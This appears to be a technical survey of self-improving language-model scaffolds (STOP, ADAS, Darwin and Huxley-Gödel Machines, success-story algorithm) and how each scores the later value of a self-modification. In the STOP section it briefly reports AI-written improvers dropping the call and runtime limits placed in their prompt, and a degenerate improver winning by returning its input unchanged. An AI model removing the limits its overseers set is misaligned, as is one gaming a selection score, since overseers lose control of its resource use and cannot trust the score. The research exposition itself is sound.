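# How self-improving language-model scaffolds estimate the later value of a self-modification

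## What a self-improving scaffold is, and why the later value of a change is hard to score

A self-improving scaffold is a program that runs a language model and uses it to rewrite the program itself. A language model only takes in text and returns text. To make it do a job such as repairing software, someone has to write code that composes the prompts, passes the model's commands to a computer, feeds the results back and decides when to stop. That code, together with the prompts and tools, is the scaffold. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, observed that writing a good scaffold for a fixed model is itself an optimisation problem, so the model can be given that job too. The scaffold changes, but the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed.

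The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern agent as a model plus a scaffold made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Many recent papers call the scaffold a "harness". According to the survey, changes to the scaffold are faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model's weights.

Most agents in this research are coding agents, which can read, write and run code. A scaffold is also code, so a coding agent can in principle edit its own. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from an agent with two tools, one for running terminal commands and one for viewing and editing files. The file tool could only show or replace a whole file. Later versions of the agent had a file tool that could show selected lines and replace a single string, and a procedure that made several attempts at a task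 and had a model pick the best. With the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting scaffold solved 19.0% of a 200-task sample and the best evolved scaffold solved 59.5%.

### The loop and its vocabulary

The coding-agent systems share a three-step loop: modify, test, keep. In Zhang and colleagues' version, an agent analyses the logs of its own benchmark run, proposes one new feature, and then receives that proposal as an ordinary programming task on its own code. An outer program tests the new version and stores it if it compiles and can still edit code. A self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own scaffold in this way.

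*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) provides useful terms for describing these systems. The archive is the set of all agent versions kept so far. Every version but the first has one parent, so the archive forms a tree. Expansion means choosing an agent in the archive and having it produce a modified child. Evaluation means running an agent on a benchmark task and recording whether it passed. A clade, a term from biology, is an agent together with all its descendants.

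The search starts from one agent and, when the budget runs out, returns one agent, a_final. Wang and colleagues write the goal of a search policy π as maximising

J(π) = E[U(a_final)],

where U is an agent's average success over all the benchmark tasks and E is the expected value. Only the agent returned at the end counts. The score of an agent halfway through a run has no value in this formula except as a clue to what the search can still reach from there.

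Expanding every agent to measure the later value of each change would be too slow and expensive. The number of expansions is limited, so expanding one agent leaves fewer for the others. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced 80 new agents. A 15-iteration run in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) cost about $7,000.

### What the benchmarks measure

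Most of the scores come from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests) in Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and the text of the issue, and has to resolve the issue by changing the code, sometimes in several files. "Verified" means that people screened the tasks to try to keep only solvable ones. Zhang and colleagues think SWE-bench was probably in language models' training data, which is one reason they also use Polyglot. Polyglot has exercises in C++, Rust, Python and other languages, and most require a solution written from scratch in a single file. Its public leaderboard lets an agent see the test results once and try again. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt and never showed the agent the results, and Wang and colleagues followed them.

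When the agent finishes, the benchmark runs its own tests on the edited code. The task scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a nearly correct repair scores the same as no repair. The agent's overall score is the share of tasks it passes.

Because full evaluation is expensive, most agents are scored on a sample of tasks. Robeyns and colleagues used 50 SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues used 10 tasks as a first check, then 50 more, and went on to 200 only for a few leading agents. Wang and colleagues used the same first 60 for their main comparison. With 60 tasks, each task passed adds 1.7 percentage points to the score. If we treat the tasks as random draws, the standard error for an agent with a true pass rate of 50% is about 6.5 points, or roughly four tasks. A child that passes two more tasks than its parent may therefore be no better.

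### A change that pays later

A larger difficulty than noise is that an agent's current score doesn't measure how well it will improve itself later. Suppose an agent passes 24 of 60 tasks and the search produces two modified versions of it. Change X adds a hint about a common type of bug to the prompt, and the X version passes 26. Change Y adds a tool that sorts the agent's failure logs and marks the step at which each attempt went wrong. The Y version still passes 24, but when it next modifies itself, the tool helps it find what needs fixing. Its next three changes add three passes each, for a total of 33. The X version still can't read its own failures well, and its next three changes add nothing. If the search ranks agents by current score alone, it keeps the X version and finishes at 26.

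Testing Y on 500 benchmark tasks instead of 60 would measure its score more precisely, but the score would still leave out Y's advantage, because the agent does not use the log-sorting tool while working on those tasks. The score does not capture Y's metaproductivity, which is an agent's capacity to lead to good agents through later self-modifications. Evidence about metaproductivity appears only after the search expands Y, and Y's score is a reason not to expand it.

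A change's later value also depends on things outside the agent. X is the better choice if the search has no expansions left, because it scores 26 against Y's 24, but Y is better if three expansions remain. Y's later value is realised only if the search returns to Y, so estimating it partly means predicting what the search rule will do. Even when Y's descendants do well, the tool may not be the cause, because the model may have come up with three good ideas that it would also have had without the tool.

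Something similar happened in a real run, the Darwin Gödel Machine's on SWE-bench. In the line of descent that led to the best agent, the new agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but the search kept building on that line and reached an agent better than all its predecessors. A rule that discarded every child worse than its parent would have cut the line off. This is good evidence against such a rule, but weaker evidence that the low-scoring changes were of type Y, because later agents may have succeeded in spite of them and part of each dip may be noise. Wang and colleagues make the broader claim that high-scoring agents can have unproductive descendants while lower-scoring ones start better lines, which they call the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch.

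### Proof in advance: the Gödel machine

The problem is older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical machine that never has to estimate the later value of a change from a score, because it rewrites itself only on proof. The machine has a single life of T time steps. Its software contains a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. Its utility at any moment is the reward it can expect from then until the end of its life:

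u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here s is the machine's complete internal state, Env is the state of the world, r(τ) is the reward at step τ, and μ is the probability distribution, possibly unknown, that governs how the world reacts.

The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever its designer can assume about the environment, and the utility function, including the cost of computing. It produces candidate rewrites paired with attempted proofs. The machine executes a rewrite once it has proved a target theorem of this form, for some time t₁:

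u(state at t₁, if the machine switches) > u(state at t₁, if it does not switch).

This comparison avoids the short-sightedness of keeping X because, as Schmidhuber points out, it covers later rewrites as well as the first. A machine that does not switch goes on searching, so the right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. The left-hand side includes everything the rewritten machine will go on to do, including its own later rewrites. A proof about the first change is therefore a proof about the whole chain of changes that it sets up. It follows, by his global optimality theorem, that if the axioms are consistent, carrying out the proven rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another.

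In the example, the rule lets the machine adopt Y immediately, with no gain in passes, if it can prove that Y will lead to later gains in expectation. It can adopt X only if it can prove that gaining two passes now is better than continuing a search that might find Y. Such a proof does not require a numerical value for either option. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove that this speedup is worth the negligible time the rewrite takes, whatever the exact utilities are.

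The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Sometimes no proof exists because the axioms are too weak. By Gödel's incompleteness result, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Even when a proof exists, the machine may not have time to find it.

For a language-model scaffold, this restriction would exclude nearly everything of interest. Zhang and colleagues hold that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. They give the example of a new tool for running tests, whose effect on a coding agent depends on the model's training and on the task. Although the tool seems obviously useful, one designed for a different setup may confuse the agent.

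A scaffold cannot prove that a change will help later, because it has no axiom about the model from which anything useful follows. Uncertainty alone would not rule out a proof. Schmidhuber anticipated that objection and answered that one can add the ordinary axioms of probability and prove statements about expected reward. But Zelikman and colleagues define the model as a black box, which the scaffold can call without any information about how it works, and the agents of Zhang and colleagues reach their models over the internet, through the companies that run them. Having the weights would not help much either, because a proof would have to establish how a model with billions of weights responds to prompts that do not exist yet, filled with failure logs from tasks the agent has not yet attempted.

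In practice, people learn what a model does with a new tool by running the model with it. The Gödel machine partly allows this, because one of its instructions turns an observed state of the machine into a theorem. The reason for that instruction is that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. But a test run of the Y version yields a theorem about 60 past outcomes, and the acceptance rule requires a theorem about the future.

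### Judgement in hindsight: the success-story algorithm

The success-story algorithm, an older method that Schmidhuber's group published in 1996 and 1997, requires no proof. It lets a learner change itself first, then undoes the changes that do not improve its rate of reward. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) applies it to a learner whose policy, the modifiable part that selects its actions, can include the procedure for changing the policy. Before each change, the learner saves the old settings on a stack. From time to time it calls the algorithm, which marks checkpoints and compares rates of reward.

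Write R(t) for all the reward collected up to time t. At a call at time t, with t′ the latest checkpoint and t″ the one before it (or the start of life), the changes made since t′ survive only if

(R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″)) / (t − t″).

The reward per unit of time since the latest checkpoint must exceed that since the checkpoint before it. If it does not, the algorithm restores the settings saved since t′, removes the latest checkpoint and repeats the test one checkpoint further back. After every call, the reward rate measured from each remaining checkpoint is higher than the rate measured from the one before it, which gives the algorithm its name.

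The reward since a change includes everything earned after later changes that it helped make possible, so a change of type Y can receive credit. Suppose a learner earns one unit an hour for ten hours, sets a checkpoint, and makes a change that leaves the rate the same. At hour 20 it makes a second change, which the first made possible, and the rate rises to three. If the algorithm is called at hour 30, the average since the checkpoint is 40/20 = 2 units an hour, against 50/30 ≈ 1.67 over the whole life, and both changes stay. If it is called at hour 20, just before the second change, both averages are 1. The test requires a strict increase, so the algorithm removes the first change, and the learner can't make the second.

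Schmidhuber and colleagues concede that when delays are unknown, there is no good way to time the calls in advance, so they let the policy learn when to trigger them. They also acknowledge that the learner has only one example for each change, the reward rate since it was made. If the tasks became easier just afterwards, the change would get the credit. They do not promise that the learner will find the best policy or improve at any particular speed.

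Both older methods assume a learner that has only one lifetime and cannot go back to try the other option. With a scaffold, one can copy an agent, reset the test environment and run the same task again. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume such repeatable trials in their theory. A search can keep both the X version and the Y version and return to either, so it no longer has to accept or reject a change permanently. It does still have to choose which agent to expand next.

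### The systems compared

Five systems cover the main ways of making that decision:

- 2023: the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), by Zelikman and colleagues.
- 2025 (conference version): Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), by Hu and colleagues.
- 2025: the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), by Robeyns and colleagues.
- 2025: the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), by Zhang and colleagues.
- 2026: the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), by Wang and colleagues, who prove that, under simplifying assumptions, exact knowledge of what each clade will yield would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine.

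Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, lists several newer systems of this kind, including HyperAgents, in which the meta-level mechanisms can also be edited. He says it is unclear whether the gains from rewriting scaffolds are real improvements in capability or only the result of test-time search.

The five systems differ in what the model rewrites, and this affects whether a change like Y can have any later benefit. ADAS uses a fixed meta agent, an agent that writes or edits other agents. As Robeyns and colleagues describe it, the meta agent edits a single function of a separate agent that does the tasks. Better log-reading in the task agent doesn't help the meta agent write the next design, so a design can help later ones only as material to build on. In SICA, the DGM and the HGM, the agent that solves the tasks also edits the code, so a better tool for reading failures carries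 over directly to the next self-modification. STOP falls between these two designs. Its improver is a program that takes a solution and a scoring function and returns a better solution. The improver rewrites itself, but the solutions that determine its score are separate programs.

| System | What the model rewrites | What carries out the rewriting | What stays fixed, apart from the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
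| STOP | The improver | The current improver | The scoring function and the set of tasks |
| ADAS | A separate agent | A meta agent | The meta agent |
| SICA | The agent itself | The best agent in the archive so far | The rule that picks the best agent |
| DGM | The agent itself | A parent drawn from the archive | Upkeep of the archive and choice of parents |
| HGM | The agent itself | A parent drawn from the archive | The rules for choosing when and what to expand or evaluate |

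## Scoring an improver by the code it improves: the Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) scores a scaffold by how well it improves other programs. A benchmark score did not reflect the benefit of change Y's log-sorting tool, but if the test is to improve programs, a tool that helps with that work can raise the score immediately.

### From a task to the meta-utility

Zelikman and colleagues define a task as a pair (u, s). The starting solution s is the source code of a program, and the utility u is a function that gives any such program a score. In their main experiment the program has to predict labels for strings of bits, and u is its accuracy. An improver I takes a task, calls the language model L and returns a new solution:

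s′ = I(u, s, L).

The improver doesn't predict any labels itself. It rewrites the program that does, and its success is u(s′), the score of the program it returns. The meta-utility of an improver is the average of these scores over a set D of training tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D.

A meta-utility of 0.7 means that the programs the improver returns are 70% accurate on average.

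An improver is also source code, and û gives any improver a score. The pair (û, I) is therefore a task too, and an improver can work on it:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

In round t, the current improver receives its own code as the solution and the meta-utility as the utility. It prompts the model for rewritten improvers, tests candidates on the training tasks, and returns one, which runs the next round. STOP repeats this for T rounds, with T fixed in advance.

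The improver receives each utility in two forms, as a function it can call and as text it can put in a prompt. For û, the text describes an average over some downstream tasks but doesn't include the tasks, so the model can't write an improver specifically for predicting bit labels. Selection can still favour an improver that suits that task. The text also includes the limits on model calls and running time, because improvers tended to drop these limits when they were written in the seed's prompt. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced the source code in the description with plain English, the model made non-trivial improvements less often.

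### The seed improver and one of its descendants

The seed improver I₀, which people wrote, is about twenty lines of Python. It does the following:

1. It gives the model a role, that of an expert computer scientist skilled at optimising algorithms.
2. It writes a prompt with the current solution and the text of the utility. The prompt asks for an improved solution whose main change is "novel and non-trivial", with the idea first and the code after it.
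3. It sets the number of copies of this prompt to the smaller of two limits: how many responses it may request per model call, and how often it may call the utility.
4. It sends all the copies in one batch at temperature 0.7. Temperature controls how much the model's answers vary.
5. It extracts the code from the answers.
6. It scores every new program with the utility and returns the best.

The last step compares the new programs only with one another. If all of them are worse than the program the improver started from, the improver still returns the best of them. So when the seed improver works on its own code, a round can replace it with a worse version.

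Zelikman and colleagues print one improver that emerged after ten rounds. It keeps a list of the three best solutions, which starts as three copies of the original. It lowers the temperature as its budget runs down, but occasionally doubles it to get more unusual answers. It tracks whether the ordinary batches or the higher-temperature ones produce more improvements and adjusts how often it tries each. It stops after three attempts without progress and returns the best solution on its list, which may be the original.

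The printed code composes the prompt once, before the loop begins, so every request shows the model the original solution and none of the better ones on the list. The search therefore doesn't build on its own results, and any advantage this improver had over the seed must have come from drawing more samples at varied temperatures and keeping the original as a fallback. The code would also crash with a division by zero if its first attempts brought no improvement.

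The same caution applies to the other strategies GPT-4 proposed, which included beam search (keeping several good candidates and extending each), simulated annealing and genetic algorithms. Many of the genetic algorithms changed random characters in the code, which is very unlikely to produce a working program. The meta-utility is useful here because it depends only on the programs a strategy produces, not on the strategy's name.

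### Why the score might favour later self-improvement

Zelikman and colleagues give two intuitions for choosing improvers this way. First, improvers that are good at improving downstream solutions are more likely to be good scaffolds in general, and so good at improving themselves. Second, selecting for improvement in a single round may lead to better improvement over several rounds.

The case for this is quite strong in principle. Rewriting an improver has the same form as rewriting a bit-label program, since both tasks take code and a score and aim to return better code. A change that helps the improver sample more widely or discard broken candidates sooner should help with both. STOP also gets its estimate sooner than a search that judges agents by their descendants. That search must first produce and test the descendants, whereas STOP can score a new improver before it has any.

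These are only intuitions, and Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that an improver that is better at improving downstream code need not be better at improving itself. For example, in their runs with GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, some improvers replaced strings at random, with a small probability for each line. This often left a short downstream program undamaged, but an improver's code is longer and so more likely to be damaged. Such an improver can do well on the training tasks and then break the next version of itself.

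A high score in one round can also fail to lead to improvement over several rounds. In some GPT-3.5 runs, most of the proposed improvers made downstream programs worse. An improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged then scored highest, because the starting program was better than the damaged ones. Once STOP selected this improver, it returned its own code unchanged too, so progress ended.

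### What the theory guarantees

An appendix to the paper proves that the meta-utility generalises from the training tasks to new tasks of the same kind. Let ū(I) be the expected score of an improver on a task drawn from a distribution 𝒟, and let D contain n tasks drawn independently from 𝒟. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every improver of at most l characters satisfies

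|û(I) − ū(I)| < ε, where ε = √[(l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n],

and |Σ| is the number of characters in the alphabet. For a single improver fixed in advance, this is the ordinary fact that an average over many samples is close to the true mean. A search picks its improver after looking at the scores, however, so the proof has to cover every program it might have picked, and the length l enters for that reason. It follows that the improver with the best meta-utility is within 2ε of the best available on new tasks.

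The bound is very loose at the scale of the experiments. For programs of 1,000 characters in a 128-character alphabet and δ = 0.05, reducing ε to 0.1 requires about 485,000 independent tasks. With n = 5, ε is about 31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main experiment also used five identical copies of one task, so its tasks were not independent draws from a wider distribution, as the lemma requires. The lemma supports the general design, particularly the decision to hide the individual tasks from the model, but the evidence for generalisation has to come from held-out tests.

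More importantly for estimating later value, the lemma covers only one use of a finished improver on a new task. Zelikman and colleagues add that the same bound holds for several uses in a row if one averages the results of several uses in training, but this covers only repeated work on a downstream program. The proof does not connect the meta-utility of I_t with that of I_{t+1}, the improver that I_t will write.

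They did work out what a score with that connection could look like. The obstacle is circularity: a good improver of improvers is one that produces good improvers of improvers, and so on. They solve it with a coin. For this purpose they switch from improvers to maximisers, programs M that receive a utility and return a solution without needing a starting one. Let ũ(M) be the average downstream score of M. For a coin that lands heads with probability λ, define

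u^λ(M) = ũ(M) with probability λ,
u^λ(M) = u^λ(M(u^λ)) with probability 1 − λ.

If the coin lands heads, M works on the downstream tasks. If it lands tails, M first produces a new maximiser, and the coin is flipped again to determine whether that one works on the tasks or produces another. With λ = 1/2, M's own downstream performance gets half the weight, that of the maximiser it writes gets a quarter, and that of the next one gets an eighth. This score comes close to a formal definition of metaproductivity, two years before the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Zelikman and colleagues warn that a program that reproduces itself under this score may be as bad as possible instead of good, because only the seed determines whether the process maximises or minimises.

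They did not use u^λ in their experiments, and in an earlier version of the paper they note that it takes more computation to evaluate. Suppose that a maximiser tests six candidates before it returns one. Every time the coin lands tails, u^λ must be evaluated seven more times, once for each candidate and once for the winner. Unless a time limit cuts the recursion short, the expected number of evaluations is finite only if 7(1 − λ) is below 1. This means λ must exceed 6/7, which puts more than 85% of the weight on immediate downstream performance. A version that is practical to compute would therefore be close to the ordinary meta-utility.

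### Results with the models of 2023

The main experiment used gpt-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, on a problem called learning parity with noise. Each 10-bit string is labelled 1 if the number of ones in a hidden subset of positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. The program receives 100 labelled strings, a few of them with wrong labels, and has to predict the true labels of 20 new ones. Zelikman and colleagues averaged its accuracy over 20 such instances. They included five copies of the task in D to average out the randomness of the improver, and used 50 new instances for the final test.

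The seed improver scored about 61%, and the mean test score over five independent runs rose in each of the first three rounds, though individual runs could fall from one round to the next. Zelikman and colleagues also ran two simple alternatives ten times each. One asked the model for a single improvement and did not test it, which scored 57.7% excluding code that failed to run and 49.6% including it. The other was a greedy improver that used all its allowed model calls, kept the best program, and repeated from there while the budget lasted, which scored 64.2%.

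The greedy improver is the more informative comparison because it beat the seed by three points by using more of the budget, without any self-modification. Writing a loop could therefore achieve part of any gain over the seed's 61%. The paper includes both baselines for reference but does not discuss how STOP's curve compares with them.

Mean performance fell over the rounds with the weaker models. With gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, only 3 of 25 runs (12%) gained at least 3%. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. The decline was more gradual with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model, partly because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as edits to the prompt or the documentation.

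| Model | Runs | Mean score over the rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4-0314 | 5 | Rises in rounds 1 to 3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 25 | Falls |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1 | Not stated separately | Falls more gradually |

The seed improver had a higher meta-utility with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%), mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote ambitious programs that ran out of time, such as one that trained a neural network for a thousand epochs. Yet self-improvement went better with GPT-4, so the starting score would have been a misleading forecast. This doesn't refute the method, since STOP compares improvers under the same model and this compares two models under the same improver, but it does show that a higher one-step score can go with worse self-improvement.

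The rise with GPT-4 also has two possible explanations. The round 1 improver may have been better than the seed at rewriting improvers, as the intuitions predict. Or each round may simply have taken another sample of rewrites from a better starting point, and the seed would have done as well if it had been used in every round. Running the seed improver in every round, always on the latest improver's code, and comparing the curves would separate the two. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines the evidence behind claims of recursive self-improvement, has a category for comparisons of an evolving improver with a frozen one over a run. It places STOP in a different category, comparison of an earlier and a later improver from the same start. That comparison is a good test of whether the later improver is better at improving downstream code, since neither starts with a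 better program, but it doesn't show why the later one is better.

There seems to be no published rerun of STOP with newer models. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on self-modifying agents, still cites the original result, a rise with GPT-4 and a fall with weaker models. Models now write far better code than any of the three tested, so these numbers are mostly of historical interest. A rerun would probably need to replace the parity task. With 10 bits there are only 1,024 possible subsets, so a program can try them all and keep the one that best fits the 100 labels. A current model would probably write that program at the first attempt. The seed would then score near the maximum, and good and mediocre improvers would get similar meta-utility scores.

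### Transfer to other tasks

Zelikman and colleagues also tested whether an improver developed on the parity task could improve other kinds of program. They took one of the better improvers after four rounds of self-improvement and gave it five new tasks without improving it further.

| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the four-round improver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String grid distance (a programming-contest problem) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
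| Modified quadratic assignment (placing facilities at locations) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3SAT (satisfying a set of logical clauses) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (dividing a network in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The later improver scored higher on all five tasks, by more than 50 points on 3SAT. This is the paper's best evidence that skill at improving one program carries over to others. An improver's own code is another program it has not trained on, so the result makes it more plausible that the skill carries over to self-improvement, though nobody measured that directly.

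The printed code of this improver suggests a simple explanation for much of the gain. It sends a batch of prompts at each of three temperatures, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and returns the best program from all three batches. It also contains a formula for adjusting the temperatures to the scores, but the adjusted values never reach the model. The improver therefore draws three times as many candidates as the seed and varies them more. This change is an improvement if the budget would otherwise go unused, and STOP produced it without instructions to do so. But a person could have made the same change quickly, and the transfer test has no greedy baseline to show how much the extra sampling alone contributed. The test also covers only one improver, which was picked because it did well.

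Later research gives some reason to take this explanation seriously. *Dalek* cites a 2026 finding that, with equal feedback and equal spending on model calls, automatic changes to scaffolds did not consistently beat simple test-time scaling (using more computation on each task). The finding is about such methods in general, so STOP may still have beaten test-time scaling on its own tasks.

### The price of the score, and one improver at a time

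The meta-utility is expensive because every evaluation contains a whole optimisation run. Zelikman and colleagues give the cost of a round as roughly

(budget_u + budget_L) × budget_û,

where each budget is the number of times an improver may use the downstream utility, the language model or the meta-utility. In one description that they print, the model may be called six times with six responses each, for each of five tests, and the meta-utility may be called 37 times. Those limits allow 6 × 6 × 5 × 37 = 6,660 responses in a round. In practice a round took about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per run.

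Parity programs finish within seconds, so the utility took little compute to run. A coding benchmark would take much more. Suppose the program to be improved is a coding agent and u is its score on 60 tasks. Scoring the agent once takes 60 task runs. Scoring the seed improver on five copies of this problem, with six candidates each and a final check of the winner, takes 5 × 7 × 60 = 2,100 task runs. Zelikman and colleagues left out benchmarks such as SWE-bench partly for this reason, and partly because scores on pass-or-fail problems are very noisy unless there are many problems. They suggest that a learned model might replace the utility when running it takes too much compute. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) similarly aims to reduce compute by scoring code edits before running them.

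"Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP): Recursively Self-Improving Code Generation" justifies the computation used in the search on the grounds that the search runs once and the resulting improver can then be used on many tasks. That works if the improver transfers well and if each task has a score that a program can compute quickly and that can be described in text.

STOP's other limitation that bears on later value is that it keeps only one improver from each round. If a round produces a worse improver, the next round starts from it, and Zelikman and colleagues note that this can cause further deterioration. Unlike the success-story algorithm, STOP has no way to undo a bad change. An improver can keep several candidates while it runs, as the ten-round improver did with its list of three. But at the end of the round it returns one program and discards the rest, including any that scored slightly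 lower but would have led to better ones later. Zelikman and colleagues expect that some approaches would do better with a population of improvers, which later systems keep in their archives.

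## Keeping every design and asking for novelty: Automated Design of Agentic Systems

STOP keeps one improver at the end of each round and discards the rest. Meta Agent Search, the algorithm introduced in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), instead keeps every agent it produces, even those that score badly, and puts all of them in the prompt from which a model writes the next one.

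### How Meta Agent Search works

The meta agent runs on GPT-4. Hu and colleagues give it a framework of fewer than 100 lines for basic operations such as calling a model and formatting prompts. It only has to write one Python function, named "forward", which takes a task and returns an answer. A run goes as follows:

1. The archive starts with some well-known designs and their scores. They include chain-of-thought (the model reasons step by step before answering), self-consistency (the model answers several times and the answers are combined, for example by majority vote) and Self-Refine (the model criticises and revises its own answer).
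2. The meta agent receives the whole archive in its prompt. It describes an idea for a new agent, names it and writes the "forward" function.
3. It reviews its proposal twice. The first review compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it isn't interesting enough, and looks for mistakes. The second checks the code against a list of common errors.
4. The new agent answers a set of validation questions. If its code crashes, the meta agent sees the error message and attempts a repair, up to five times.
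5. The agent and its score go into the archive, and the process repeats from step 2, for 25 or 30 iterations in all.

Hu and colleagues describe both reviews as ensuring novelty, but in the prompts they print, only the first review mentions it.

The meta agent never edits itself, and Hu and colleagues mention that possibility only as future work, so the system has no estimate of a self-modification's later value. A design can still be worth more than its score suggests, because a later design may reuse part of it. Meta Agent Search allows for this without forecasting it. It includes every design in every prompt, so there are no parents to choose and weak designs don't compete with strong ones for expansion. The meta agent's instructions are to maximise the score "by proposing interestingly new agents" and to look for lessons and stepping stones in the archive. Meta Agent Search leaves the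 balance between high scores and unusual ideas to the model.

### The argument from open-ended search

The term "stepping stone" comes from research on open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new things without converging on one goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that rewarding progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it, because the necessary intermediate steps may look like steps backwards. They give the example of a finger trap, where you have to push your fingers together before you can get them out. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to identify these steps in advance. They therefore propose novelty as a proxy, since a search that rewards everything genuinely different will also reward the useful discoveries, even though nobody can know beforehand which those are.

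Their algorithm, novelty search, scores an individual x by how much its behaviour differs from that of its k nearest neighbours μ₁, …, μ_k, which come from the current population and a permanent archive of earlier novel individuals:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over the k neighbours.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends lead close to the goal. They defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it ended up. On the harder maze, selecting robots by their closeness to the goal succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, selecting them at random in 4, and selecting them by novelty in 39. This is strong evidence that a sensible-looking score can be useless as a guide. But when they removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection by closeness to the goal in 2. Meyerson and Miikkulainen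 (2017) also point out, in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, that when many behaviours are possible, novelty search can spend most of its resources in areas that will never produce anything promising.

Agent design is more like the maze without outer walls, because one can always write another workflow that differs from all the earlier ones and answers no more questions. Meta Agent Search relies on the language model to tell useful novelty from trivial novelty, an idea taken from *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023). *OMNI* argues that trivial variations can satisfy a formula for novelty, while models trained on human writing have learned a human sense of what is interesting. It also argues that people often know intuitively what may be useful much later. If models share that intuition, asking for interesting designs is an indirect way of asking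 for designs with later value. The evidence in *OMNI* comes from choosing practice tasks for agents that learn in simulated worlds, where having a model filter out boring tasks improved learning. Those experiments did not test whether a model can predict which agent design will supply a part for a better one, which is a different kind of judgement.

### Stepping stones on ARC

Hu and colleagues give one detailed example of weak designs that became useful, from a run on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In iteration 3 the meta agent wrote a design that generates several chain-of-thought answers, refines them and combines the best. Many later designs reused this pattern. The meta agent introduced several kinds of feedback in iteration 5, "experts" that judge traits such as efficiency and simplicity in iteration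 11, and simulated human feedback in iteration 12. According to Hu and colleagues, these three ideas did not score highly when they first appeared, so a search that kept only its top scorer could have lost them. The best agent of the run combined all three.

The printed code of that agent gives some reason to doubt that the feedback did much. One line, commented as a way to avoid redundancy, splits all the feedback into single words, removes duplicates and joins the remaining words in arbitrary order, so the model that refines the program gets a scrambled word list. The agent also makes up to 41 model calls per puzzle, while the self-consistency baseline draws five answers. The agent tests its candidate programs on the example grids and ranks them by how many examples they pass. Extra sampling and testing could account for much of the gain, as with the improvers in STOP, and Hu and colleagues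 report no run with the feedback removed. The three ideas clearly survived into the best agent, but this doesn't show that they improved it.

On 60 easy puzzles with small grids, each attempted five times with GPT-3.5, the best agent scored 13.7%, a modest gain over the 8.0% for self-consistency. Hu and colleagues picked their top ARC agents by accuracy on the same test puzzles, which favours agents that scored well by chance.

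### Results on other benchmarks, and transfer

The results on reading and maths are stronger. Hu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of four benchmarks, again with GPT-4 as the meta agent and GPT-3.5 running the agents. Each search cost about $300. The results date from 2024, and both models are now far behind the best.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive at the start |
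| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (reading comprehension, F1 score) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 39.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 65.9% | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6% | 34.6% | 32.7% |

The 95% intervals for the last three benchmarks extend about 3 points on either side, so the differences on MMLU and GPQA could be noise. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer these questions and that no scaffold could supply it.

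The last column shows that starting without the hand-written designs made the result worse on DROP but 14 points better on MGSM. Hu and colleagues think the search explored more broadly in maths because it had no ready-made patterns. If so, putting archived designs in the prompt can narrow the search as well as supply it with parts.

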